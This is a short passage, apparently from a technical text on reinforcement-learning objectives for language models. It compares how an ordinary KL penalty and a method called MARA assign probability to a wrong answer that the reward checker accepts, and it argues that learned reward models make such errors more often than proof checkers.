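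An even split also makes the reward's mistakes more harmful. Suppose the third answer is wrong but the checker accepts it. As β approaches zero, an ordinary KL penalty leaves this answer with a probability of 10%, while MARA's target raises it to 33%. A learned reward model makes such mistakes more often than a proof checker, so preserving the reference model's proportions is safer when using one, unless the reference model itself favors the wrong answer.
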